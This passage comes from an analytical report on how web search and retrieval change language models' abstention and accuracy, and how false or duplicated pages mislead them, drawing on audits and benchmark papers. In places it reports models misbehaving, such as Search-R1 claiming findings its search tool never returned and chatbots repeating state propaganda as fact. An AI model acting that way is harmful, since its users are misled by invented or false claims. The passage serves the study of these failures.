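Without retrieval, the average configuration abstained on about 66 of the 700 answerable questions. One round of retrieval cut this to about 19 and added the equivalent of 309 correct answers, with partly correct answers counting as half. At most about 66 of these can have come from abstentions, so most of the gain came from replacing wrong answers rather than from recovering coverage.

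The type of question explains much of the conflict with Xie and colleagues' results. Many of their questions, such as the one about the winner of the 2030 World Cup, are visibly unanswerable. Their models already abstained on about half of the unanswerable questions, and searching could do little except make them more likely to answer. A question about copper horse armour, however, looks ordinary until the model reads a page that lists every material except copper. Thakur and colleagues' prompt also gave the models a set sentence for declining, whereas Xie and colleagues' basic prompt apparently did not mention abstaining.

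The averages also hide large differences between models. Retrieval raised correct abstention from 6.0% to 83.3% for Gemma 4 31B with reasoning off, but only from 8.7% to 13.0% for Qwen3-Next 80B. For Qwen3 30B with reasoning off, correct abstention fell from 49.0% to 44.7%. Across the open models, accuracy rose with size, but correct abstention was not significantly related to size. Across all 27 models, it was not significantly related to release date either.

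### Related text that lacks the answer

These cases differ in whether the retrieved text is sufficient, Joren and colleagues' term for text that contains enough information to support a plausible answer, even if that answer is false. Text on the right subject can still be insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

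Human annotators labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and retrieved texts, and found the text insufficient in 52. The published percentages for those 52 pairs correspond to the following counts.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 8 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 19 | 28 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5 | 18 | 29 |

These models date from 2024. The experiment also doesn't show how they would have responded to the same questions without any text, so it shows that models often answer when the text is insufficient, but not that the text caused them to answer.

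Elsewhere, Joren and colleagues compare abstention with and without retrieval. With retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. They call this paradoxical and suggest that any context makes a model more confident. But the figures seem to come from FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts. The retrieved text was sufficient for 77.4% of these questions, so most of the abstentions should have disappeared. The errors that matter are among the remaining 22.6%, and an overall abstention rate does not isolate them.

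A model also should not always abstain when the text is insufficient. On larger question sets, the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. They could answer some without the text, the text supplied one missing step for others, and they could guess on yes-or-no questions. In the Minecraft test, GPT-OSS 120B got 19.8% of the supposedly unanswerable questions right without retrieval, apparently by applying old rules to new items. When search leads a model to answer a question it would otherwise have abstained on, the answer may therefore sometimes be correct by luck.

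The effect of search depends more on whether the retrieved text offers a substitute for the missing answer or shows that the answer is missing. When asked for the location of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 first replied that no verified coordinates exist. After one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania that some people identify with Atlantis. When asked "Who was playing when the shooting started?", Llama 3.2 3B first replied with a question about which shooting the user meant. After a search, it described a 2004 attack at a nightclub in Ohio.

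Xie and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the problem, but they also had a judge model classify the documents that six models retrieved for unanswerable questions. The models correctly abstained 16% to 20% of the time when none of the documents indicated that the question was flawed or had no known answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of them did. Documents that indicated this made up 13% to 22% of those retrieved by the five models with published counts, presumably because people write more often about what they know than about what nobody knows.

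This comparison overstates the effect of the documents if questions with well-documented flaws are also easier to recognise as flawed. To test the effect directly, the researchers added ten artificial documents per question to the collection, each explaining why the information was unavailable. Correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 53.8%, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 70.9%. The search tool may rarely have retrieved the new documents, so the small gain is inconclusive.

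Thakur and colleagues changed what the system retrieved by removing the short scenario that opens each question, such as a player riding a horse across the plains. These scenarios lead the search towards familiar pages. For 71% of the unanswerable questions, the retrieved passages included one that the scenario was based on. Removing the scenarios raised average correct abstention from 50.9% to 57.4%, and the rate rose for all ten models tested. The models no longer saw the scenarios either, so the improvement may not come entirely from the different passages.

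### One round or several

Extra rounds of retrieval significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40 Minecraft configurations and significantly raised it in none. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose by less than a point.

One question is about the types of the Sulfur Cube, a creature missing from the older wiki pages. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B gave three made-up types. After one round of retrieval, it correctly abstained. After further rounds, it retrieved a page about the Magma Cube, answered that the two were the same creature, and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes.

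Part of the decline comes from reading more text. Across 11 models, correct abstention averaged 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten passages fetched at once, and 44.9% with extra search rounds. The rest of the decline could come from the new queries or from prompting the model to judge whether its passages are enough to answer, but not whether it should answer at all.

Averages for eight models that Thakur and colleagues tested with different numbers of passages, all fetched in one round, show how the exchange worsens:

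| Passages | Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 58.5% |
| 2 | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| 3 | 68.2% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 70.4% | 52.4% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 49.9% |

Going from one passage to two raised accuracy by nearly 10 points and reduced abstention by 2.5 points. Going from five to ten reduced abstention by the same amount but raised accuracy by less than 2 points.

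A more elaborate retriever, which rewrote the query and re-ranked the results, had a similar effect. It raised average accuracy for 12 models from 70.1% to 71.4% and lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 49.8%. Correct abstention fell for all 12 models, though few of the individual drops were statistically significant. Plain keyword search gave the highest correct abstention, 59.4%, but the lowest accuracy, 65.7%. A retriever that is better at finding related passages may also return more passages that seem to answer the question but don't.

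Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let o4-mini use its own search tool with limits from 0 to 19 searches. The average of its accuracy on answerable questions and its correct abstention on unanswerable ones rose from 57.4% without search to 59.9% with a limit of one and 60.9% with a limit of three. It then stayed roughly level, ending at 60.1% with a limit of 19, where each correct response cost almost twice as much as at a limit of three. The rate of correct abstention fell from 52.3% without search to 46.3% at the highest limit.

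The researchers also estimated how many searches were unnecessary. They took questions that six models had handled correctly, removed the later searches one at a time, and had the model respond using what remained. The models had averaged 0.62 searches per question, but 0.36 would have led to the same outcome.

Whether additional rounds are worthwhile depends on how often users ask questions that the sources cannot answer. In the Minecraft averages, the first round improved the results on both answerable and unanswerable questions, so it helps whatever the mix. The later rounds raised the score on answerable questions by about 1 point per 100 at λ = 1, but lowered it on unanswerable questions by about 10 if premise denials count as errors. At those rates, the later rounds raise the overall score only when fewer than about 9% of questions are unanswerable, not counting the resources the searches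 use.

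## What happens when the retrieved sources are wrong?

The outdated Minecraft pages misled models mostly by leaving out information, but a search can also return a page that states something false. Suppose a fan site wrongly names Donald Sutherland as the star of the MASH television series. If a model that would otherwise have abstained repeats the name, its score falls from 0 to −λ. If a model that would have remembered Alan Alda repeats it, its score falls from 1 to −λ, a loss of 1 + λ points. Either model can cite the page, which gives the user more reason to believe the wrong answer than if it were a guess from memory.

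In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, social media posts claimed that a Chinese cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), a monthly audit by the news-rating company NewsGuard, traced how the claim spread. The posts showed a screenshot from the tracking website Flightradar24 with a plane icon above Iran, but the site's flight history shows that none of the flights entered Iranian airspace. Two established outlets, The Telegraph and News.com.au, repeated the claim. Six days after it first appeared, six of 11 chatbots repeated it as fact, and Perplexity's account on X cited "multiple credible reports". Those reports apparently all relied on the same misreading of genuine data, so they did not confirm the claim independently.

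Other false pages are deliberate fakes. *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025) describes a fabricated report that imitated the Romanian outlet Digi24 and claimed that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six chatbots repeated this as fact, and several linked to the Pravda network, a Russian operation that creates false news sites.

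A model can also misread an accurate page. *ECHOSPEC* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) describes search agents that were asked where the composer of the song "A House Is Not a Motel" died. Two agents correctly identified him as Arthur Lee, but then found the biography of a British politician with the same name and answered Avening, Gloucestershire, instead of Memphis.

### Audits of public chatbots

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares how ten leading chatbots responded to false claims in the news in August 2024 and August 2025. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other two.

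| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not respond | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

Non-responses fell by 31 points, while debunks rose by 14 and repeated falsehoods by 17. By the rule $c > \lambda w$, that exchange is worthwhile only if λ is below about 0.8. NewsGuard (2025) also gives a broader failure rate that counts non-responses as failures. By that measure the chatbots improved, as the rate fell from 49% to 35%.

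According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims from the company's catalogue and put each one to a chatbot in three ways, for a total of 30 prompts. One version is neutral, one assumes that the claim is true, and one tries to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. A reply that repeats the claim with a caveat still counts as false. Since every prompt concerns a known falsehood, the 35% is not an error rate for ordinary news questions.

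NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, but its figures don't isolate the effect of search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* notes that developers gave chatbots web access and also made them decline fewer prompts. The models and the news changed too. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a false claim rate of only 20% across 11 chatbots. The rate then rose by 15 points in a month, almost as much as over the whole year.

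The results for individual chatbots don't clearly show that search caused the rise in false claims either. Perplexity was already a search-based product in 2024, yet its rate of false claims rose from zero to about 47%. Mistral's rate stayed at 37% and Claude's at 10%. With 30 prompts per chatbot, a single reply changes the rate by more than 3 percentage points.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem. Its *Detox Your AI* advertises its source ratings and data on false claims to AI companies. Stelter's *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem* reports that the company launched its own chatbot in 2026 at $6 a month, and that one of its chief executives said rivals' weakness against foreign disinformation had helped create the opening. This commercial interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but NewsGuard picks the claims and marks the replies itself.

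In July 2026, the US radio network NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with ordinary search. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies, and wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with web access answered the questions, and NPR collected the results from four search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August, reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. The search results left stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries above those results did so more often still, though Google's summaries debunked most of the stories.

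The comparison defined failure leniently for both sides. A chatbot failed only if it did not challenge the story at all. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically, so one fact-check among nine false links was enough to pass. Meta AI attributed one false story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and cast doubt on it only in the sixth paragraph. NPR did not count such replies as debunks, but they were not complete failures either.

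The chatbots, summaries and links were all tested on the same questions in the same month, so their results can be compared. The 2026 test doesn't show that chatbots have improved since 2025, because it had no malicious prompts, covered only state propaganda, included fewer chatbots and used a different marking scheme. It also doesn't isolate the effect of search, because every chatbot had web access.

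### When memory and the page disagree

To measure the effect of a false page, researchers have to keep the model and the question the same and change only the text. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) did this in *ClashEval* with 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They altered the answer in each question's relevant document by varying amounts, and had six models answer with and without it.

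| Model | Follows false text when its memory is right | Follows correct text when its memory is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

The paper's summary says that models override correct memories more than 60% of the time, which is true only of the two GPT models.

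Small errors were more persuasive than large ones. When asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory; the reference answer was 30 mg. It changed its answer to 45 when the document said 45, but kept its answer of 20 when the document said 300. The model was also less likely to follow the document when it was more confident in its answer from memory, by 1 to 4.5 percentage points for each 10-point rise in that answer's probability.

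Wu, Wu and Zou built a simple method for choosing between a model's memory and a retrieved document. The model answers once without the document and once with it. The method ranks each answer's probability against those of the model's other answers given under the same condition, and keeps the answer from memory if it ranks higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. The published error rates imply that, when the model's memory was right and the text was false, it followed the text in about 21% of cases, down from 61%. They also imply that, when its memory was wrong and the text was right, it kept the answer from memory in about 17% of cases, up from 4%.

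The test gave both kinds of case equal weight, but false pages are presumably much rarer in ordinary searches. GPT-4o got 46.7% of the questions right from memory. At these rates, the correction would raise its accuracy only if more than about a quarter of the retrieved pages were wrong.

Newer models still follow false text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gave five models a single passage that contradicted what they knew. Four of them followed it almost as often when their memory was certain (94% to 99% of the time) as when it was uncertain (97% to 100%). *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol followed misleading context in 40% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 82%. Those errors came mainly from misleading worked examples in the prompt, so the rates may not apply to web pages.

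*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models more readily adopt an error that is already plausible to them. A page that names Sutherland would therefore be more likely to mislead a model than one that names an arbitrary actor, and tests that use arbitrary errors may understate the risk.

Search agents can look for more evidence, but they don't always do so. *DRNOISE* (2026) added one plausible false document to a collection that still contained the true records. When the false document stated an answer directly, agents did not consistently check it against those records. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes how such an error can persist, because what an agent reads early influences its later queries, which documents it opens and when it stops searching.

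### How copies hide the evidence

Several pages that agree are strong evidence only if they are independent. Suppose two answers seem equally likely at first, and a page names the right one 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time. One page makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of the answer it names. Eight independent pages that agree make the odds $4^8$ to 1, or about 65,000 to 1. If seven of the pages copied the eighth, the odds are still 4 to 1.

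Yang, Zeng and Li tested how agents handle a false answer repeated across sources. They used 1,114 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, each with a primary passage that states the correct answer. They left this passage in the collection and added one, three or eight pages that gave the same false answer in different words. The agents could search up to four times and received three passages per search.

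One question asked when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. That person was William Randolph Hearst, who entered it in 1887. Eight added pages incorrectly gave the year as 1890. Search-R1 searched once, retrieved three of those pages, and answered 1890 without looking up Hearst.

Eight copies of a false answer overturned 58% to 73% of previously correct answers across five ordinary models and seven trained search agents. Size did not help, as a 32-billion-parameter model switched to the false answer in 63% of these cases and a 7-billion-parameter model in 61%. Eight copies of the true answer raised the accuracy of four agents from between 17% and 26% to between 48% and 57%.

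The next table covers three 7-billion-parameter agents and only questions they had already answered correctly. "Deference" is the share of these questions on which they switched to the false answer.

| Agent | Found the primary passage: 1 copy → 8 copies | Deference if found: 1 → 8 | Deference if not found: 1 → 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, no search training | 53% → 20% | 39% → 31% | 52% → 70% |
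| Trained with an outcome reward | 72% → 31% | 27% → 34% | 57% → 82% |
| Trained with a penalty for errors | 65% → 22% | 31% → 25% | 66% → 85% |

With eight copies, agents that had retrieved the primary passage deferred 25% to 34% of the time, compared with 70% to 85% for those that had not. The copies were harmful mainly because they filled the top search results, which kept the primary passage out of the context and led the agent to stop searching early. Search-R1's average number of searches fell from 2.49 to 1.89. If the untrained Qwen model had found the primary passage as often as it did with one copy, its deference at eight copies would have been about 49% instead of 62%.

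Finding the passage may not be the whole cause, because agents may find it more often on easier questions. When the researchers forced Search-R1 to make at least three searches, it found the passage on 29.5% of all questions instead of 14.0%, but its deference fell only from 64.4% to 55.5%. Yang, Zeng and Li attribute this to agents searching for confirmation of the false answer, and to agents still accepting the eight copies' answer after retrieving the primary passage. In one case, the copies credited Tim Hanseroth with a song that his twin brother Phil had written. Search-R1 searched for Tim, found that he did work with the singer, and treated this as confirmation.

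### Training agents to look past the copies

The EchoSpec method trains agents on altered versions of the document collection. Some versions contain copies of a false answer and others copies of the true one. The wording is identical except for the answer, so the agent can't use style or the number of copies to tell which answer is true. In another version the evidence is missing, and the agent should abstain.

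In the first stage, a 32-billion-parameter model answers questions using a hint that names the articles leading to the answer. The researchers keep the runs in which the model answers correctly and searches for an article only after the question or a retrieved passage has mentioned it. They then delete the hint from these runs and fine-tune the smaller model on them.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with these rewards:

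| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, primary passage retrieved | 1 |
| Abstention when the evidence is missing | 1 |
| Correct answer, primary passage not retrieved | 0.25 |
| Abstention when the question has an answer | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −0.1 |

The agent also earns up to 0.45 for retrieving the primary passage and the articles that lead to it, regardless of its answer. Answering beats abstaining when the agent is more than 9% sure if it has retrieved the passage, or more than 29% sure if it hasn't. Both thresholds are low because the error penalty λ is only 0.1. The researchers leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of the penalty's size, as it did with the search penalties described earlier. During a run, the search tool hides passages the agent has already seen, so new queries don't return the same copies.

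The table compares EchoSpec with other defences on Qwen2.5 7B. The last three columns cover all questions, including those the agent had previously got wrong.

| System | Deference, 1 copy | Deference, 8 copies | Found the passage, 8 copies | Correct, 8 copies | Abstained, evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Outcome reward | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
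| TrustRAG | 35.4% | 22.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% | 48.0% |
| MADAM-RAG | 7.4% | 48.4% | 7.0% | 2.8% | 84.4% |
| EchoSpec | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |
| EchoSpec with TrustRAG | 13.8% | 12.8% | 29.4% | 19.0% | 36.5% |

TrustRAG groups similar passages and removes suspicious groups. With eight copies of a false page, models deferred to the false claim less often with TrustRAG than with EchoSpec, but they also gave fewer correct answers because TrustRAG cannot retrieve the evidence that the copies displaced. It helped little against a single false page. It also removes true pages that resemble each other, and it roughly halved accuracy when the eight copies were true.

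With eight copies, EchoSpec tripled the share of correct answers to 16.7%, still well below the 27.3% that the same agent achieved without copies. Its performance also depends partly on how closely the wording matches its training copies. With eight copies, deference was 19.0% when the same language model wrote the training and test copies, and 38.8% when a different model wrote the test copies. The method assumes that the primary passage is true. When the researchers rewrote that passage to state a false answer, they counted the false answer as correct.

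### Weighting sources, tracing them or abstaining

One remedy is to use only trusted sources. NewsGuard says its chatbot draws only on news sources it rates as generally reliable, so that no Russian or Chinese hoaxes can reach its answers. Such a list would exclude the Pravda sites, but not every false claim. The Telegraph and News.com.au both repeated the cargo-plane story, though NewsGuard had scored them 75 and 100 out of 100, respectively. The system must also check where a page comes from. Axios reports that chatbots confused established publications with Russian imitations, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* finds that a claimed source changes a model's answer even when the claim is unverified.

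Looking for independent evidence works better against copied claims, provided the system counts origins rather than pages. This is hard to automate. In the EchoSpec tests, a filter that merged pages with a shared writing pattern did not reduce deference, which at eight copies was 59.4% with the filter and 58.8% without it. Asking several agents doesn't help if they all read the same pages. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents with a shared feed accepted a false rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or a judge reviewed the original material. Looking up the underlying record works better, as when EchoSpec searched for Hearst's biography and NewsGuard checked the flight history. This takes more searches, and some claims have no accessible record.

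The third option is to abstain when the evidence conflicts. Doing so whenever a page contradicts the model's memory would lose most of the benefit of searching, because search helps most when the memory is wrong. Suppose that 90% of pages are right and that their errors are unrelated to what the model knows. If the model's memory is as accurate as GPT-4o's was on ClashEval, the page would be right in about 83% of disagreements, so following it beats abstaining as long as λ is below about 4.8. If only 60% of pages were right, as might happen with a fast-moving rumour, the page would be right in about 44% of disagreements, and abstaining would be better for any λ above 0.8.

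Conflict between independent sources is a better reason to abstain, but a system can still abstain too often. MADAM-RAG, which has several model instances debate the retrieved documents, abstained on 76% of the questions even when the collection contained no false copies. Abstaining on conflict also works only if the agent retrieves sources that disagree. All three passages that Search-R1 received about Hearst gave the year as 1890, so there was no conflict to detect.

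## Do agents admit that their search found nothing?

A search can fail without returning anything false. Most search tools return their closest matches even if none is relevant, so the agent gets the same kind of output whether or not it contains the answer.

Suppose an agent is asked who played Benjamin Pierce on television, but no passage in its collection names Alan Alda. It searches for "MASH television series cast" and gets passages about the 1970 film. It then tries "actor who played Benjamin Pierce" and gets a passage that names Donald Sutherland. A third query, worded differently, returns the same passages. The agent can now answer with Sutherland's name, abstain, keep searching or, if it remembers the answer, name Alda. To choose well, it has to judge whether its queries were poor or the collection lacks the answer.

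*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives a formula for how much each failure should affect that judgement. Let $h$ be the probability that the collection holds the answer, and $f$ the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

$$\frac{h f (1-f)^k}{1-h+h(1-f)^k}$$

The table shows the results for $h$ = 0.6 and $f$ = 0.5.

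| Failed searches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the collection holds the answer | 60% | 43% | 27% | 16% | 9% |
| Chance that the next search finds it | 30% | 21% | 14% | 8% | 4% |

If finding the answer scores 1 point more than abstaining and each search deducts 0.05 points, the agent should stop after four failures. With $f$ = 0.2, four failures would still leave a 38% chance that the answer is there, so an agent that writes poor queries learns less from each failure. The formula assumes that the agent knows both probabilities and recognises a successful search, and that searches succeed or fail independently. Reworded queries that return the same passages are not independent, so their failures are weaker evidence that the answer is missing than the formula implies.

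An agent can also stop too early. *SciExplore* (2026) describes one that had to find mutations in the RNLS gene linked to amyloid deposits in the brain. It saw no direct match on the first page of results and concluded that no evidence existed, without trying a broader query.

### When the tool reports a miss

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what agents do when the search tool reports that it found nothing reliable. They used 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA. The agents could search 21 million Wikipedia passages up to eight times per question, and their instructions allowed them to answer "unknown".

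The researchers made the questions unanswerable from the available sources by deleting the articles that held the answer, along with any other passage that contained it. They then checked all 266,969 passages that the agents had received and found no accepted answer in any of them, so a model could answer correctly only from memory.

The table gives averages over the two question sets. In the last three columns, the tool returned a notice instead of passages, saying that it had found no reliable results and that the collection might lack the information.

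| Agent | Correct, usual passages | Wrong, usual passages | Abstained, usual passages | Correct, notice | Wrong, notice | Abstained, notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 82% | 14% | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 62% | 31% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 50% | 28% | 11% | 26% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32% | 41% | 2% | 33% | 40% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 51% | 1% | 45% | 47% | 4% |
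| Search-R1 | 4% | 96% | 0% | 5% | 94% | 1% |

Across the two Qwen models and Haiku, the notice raised average abstention from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. It also reduced correct answers by about 3 per 100 questions, so it was a net benefit for any λ above about 0.05. With the usual passages, 65% of the agents' wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage, as an agent would if it answered "Sutherland".

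Search-R1 abstained in fewer than 1% of its runs even with the notice. Its training never rewarded the answer "unknown". The notice mainly made it search more, from 2.9 to 4.6 times per question on Natural Questions. It also often claimed findings that the tool had not returned.

Average abstention for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, but these models often knew the answer. With the notice, they answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory and about 43% incorrectly. At those rates, always answering scores higher than always abstaining if λ is below about 0.9. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because the study graded answers by matching text and marked some correct ones wrong. The table leaves out nearly a quarter of Sonnet's runs because they ended without an answer, which the study counts separately from abstaining.

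The wording of the notice also affected how often models abstained. The Qwen models and Haiku abstained about 79% of the time when the tool returned an empty list or a bare code for "no result", slightly less often than with the explanation. Adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised abstention to 92.5%. When the tool returned its usual passages with a warning that they might be irrelevant, the models abstained only 29.2% of the time.

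Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded more to an instruction in the system prompt (the developer's standing directions to the model) to answer "unknown" unless the search results contained supporting evidence. Their average abstention rate rose to 17.3%, which Chandradevan and colleagues present as a reason to put the instruction there. But most of Opus's new abstentions replaced correct answers. Its correct answers fell from 41% to 26%, while its wrong answers fell only from 51% to 47%. That tradeoff makes sense only if λ is above about 4 or if every answer needs a source. Sonnet lost about 3 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided about 6 wrong ones.

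### What false refusals cost

The notice in these tests was always justified, because the researchers knew which articles they had deleted. A search tool in real use would have to predict a miss from its own results, and would sometimes withhold good passages. Chandradevan and colleagues tried several detectors. A simple one based on statistics of the keyword-match scores caught only 16% of the misses on Natural Questions and 37% on HotpotQA when Qwen3-8B was searching.

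The next table covers two stronger detectors on HotpotQA. The reranker is a model that scores how well each passage fits the query, and the tool reports a miss if the best score is too low. The judge is a language model that discards every passage that could not support an answer, and the tool reports a miss if none is left. The two middle columns show how often the agent received at least one notice.

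| Agent | Detector | Notice, answer missing | Notice, answer present | Abstained, answer missing | Correct, answer present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0% | 0% | 12.3% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reranker | 61.0% | 11.3% | 45.0% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Judge | 71.0% | 34.3% | 57.0% | 27.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | None | 0% | 0% | 40.7% | 54.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Reranker | 85.0% | 20.3% | 45.0% | 54.3% |
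| Haiku 4.5 | Judge | 93.3% | 51.7% | 57.3% | 45.3% |

Chandradevan and colleagues warn that a compliant agent loses the answer with each false refusal, but the measured loss was smaller. With the judge as the detector, Qwen3-8B received a false notice on about a third of the answerable questions but lost only 1 point of accuracy. It would have got many of those questions wrong anyway, and it could search again after a notice. Haiku lost almost 9 points with the same detector, and Qwen3-32B lost 8.

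The researchers also conclude that the detector limits how often compliant agents abstain. This fits Qwen3-8B, which usually searched once or twice. But Haiku searched about six times per question, so a notice on one search often came alongside passages from the others. The reranker gave Haiku at least one notice on 85% of the questions with a missing answer, yet its abstention rose by only 4 points.

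### Recognising useless results and searching again

Even without a notice, an agent could stop after reading enough useless results. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* by replacing a search tool's results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. The agents had eight actions per question, including submitting an answer. To get an agent's assessment of each result without affecting the run, the researchers added a one-word question to a copy of the conversation.

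Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five search results in a row useless on 284 questions, and it stopped to answer on only one of them. In one run where it didn't stop, it dismissed every result as irrelevant. At the sixth step it recalled that someone named Barlow was in a band, apparently a fact it needed, but it kept searching until it ran out of actions and never answered. When the researchers removed the search tool after five useless results, it answered correctly. They chose this run partly because that forced answer was right.

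The agents whose judgements the researchers recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. After five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Sonnet 5 did better, but it still used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where the researchers' rule would have stopped it. The results were similar when the failures were harder to spot because the paragraphs were on the right subject. In that test, the unaided agents stopped after five useless judgements on 2% to 23% of questions.

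Overestimating the next search explains only part of this. Qwen3-8B did overestimate its chance of success if it continued. Llama 3.1 8B underestimated the value of answering at once, but it also answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

The study measures whether agents stop searching, but it gives no credit for abstaining. It counts an unanswered question as wrong, so Zhang and colleagues treat Haiku's 114 correct answers out of 284 forced ones as a clear gain. If the other 170 were wrong, guessing after five failures beats abstaining only when λ, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a correct one, is below about 0.67. For the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which were right 15% to 17% of the time after five failures, the limit is about 0.2. In most uses, such a model should stop searching and then abstain.

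*HopRefusalBench* (2026) tests abstention with questions that require several linked facts but have a false premise or another defect. Across ten models, search removed more correct refusals than it added. The main failures were made-up answers and searches that ran until the limit. Many agents continued even after reading decisive evidence that they should stop.

### Search limits as deadlines

Zhang and colleagues' basic prompt did not mention the limit of eight actions, which could explain some of the extra searching. They therefore added the limit, a running count of the actions left, and permission to answer from memory. On a failing source, the three smallest models then gave between 51% and 79% of their answers on the last action. When the researchers doubled the limit, the models typically answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many searches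 and got no more questions right.

An agent that answers at the deadline can score as well as one that responds to evidence. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step of different runs:

$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})$$

An agent has a positive Δ if it stops because it has accumulated useless results, and a Δ of zero if it stops on a fixed schedule. The unaided open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02. A negative value can be reasonable, since an agent with one useful result may have enough to answer. But in a separate analysis of the smaller models, each further useless result slightly lowered their chance of stopping.

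Other prompts changed when the models stopped searching but did not make that decision depend on the evidence. Given only permission to answer from memory, Qwen3-8B often stopped too soon. When the tool was set to recover after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result. Written-out reasoning had a similar effect on Qwen3-32B. Deducting 0.05 points per search did not keep the smaller models from searching until the deadline, and showing them a running count of useless results did not make them use that count to decide when to stop.

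A rule in the code around the model did work. It removed the search tool after the agent had judged five consecutive results useless. Δ rose to between 0.33 and 0.37 for the open models, as expected when code makes the decision. More usefully, success averaged over working, failing and recovering tools rose by 3 to 10 points for these models and Haiku. Doubling the limit did not delay the forced stop. A crude program that marked results as useless when they shared few words with the question worked about as well as the agents' own judgements.

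The cut-off of five suits tools that recover after at most three failures. When the tool recovered only after five failures, the cut-off lowered Qwen3-8B's success by about 21 points, because it ended the search just before the results improved. As in the formula at the start of this section, the right number of attempts depends on how likely the next one is to work.

### Stopping before an action

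In question answering, stopping late wastes searches and may lead to a wrong answer, but an agent that books travel or edits files can do damage before it stops. AgentAbstain, a set of paired tasks by Liu and colleagues, covers eight situations in which an agent should decline or ask the user. In five of them, the agent can see the problem from the request and its list of tools, while in the other three it has to use the tools to find the problem. The last column averages the 17 models' scores.

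| Situation | Example | Visible | Both tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | "Send the patient's record", with no patient named | Before acting | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail" | Before acting | 39% |
| Conflicting constraints | A flight out of Paris on the day the user travels to Paris | Before acting | 33% |
| High stakes | Posting the user's salary to a company channel | Before acting | 36% |
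| Inadequate tools | Converting a file with tools that can only read it | Before acting | 67% |
| Essential tool fails | The third of four necessary steps always returns an error | During the task | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user gives 2 pm for a meeting, the calendar 3 pm | During the task | 28% |
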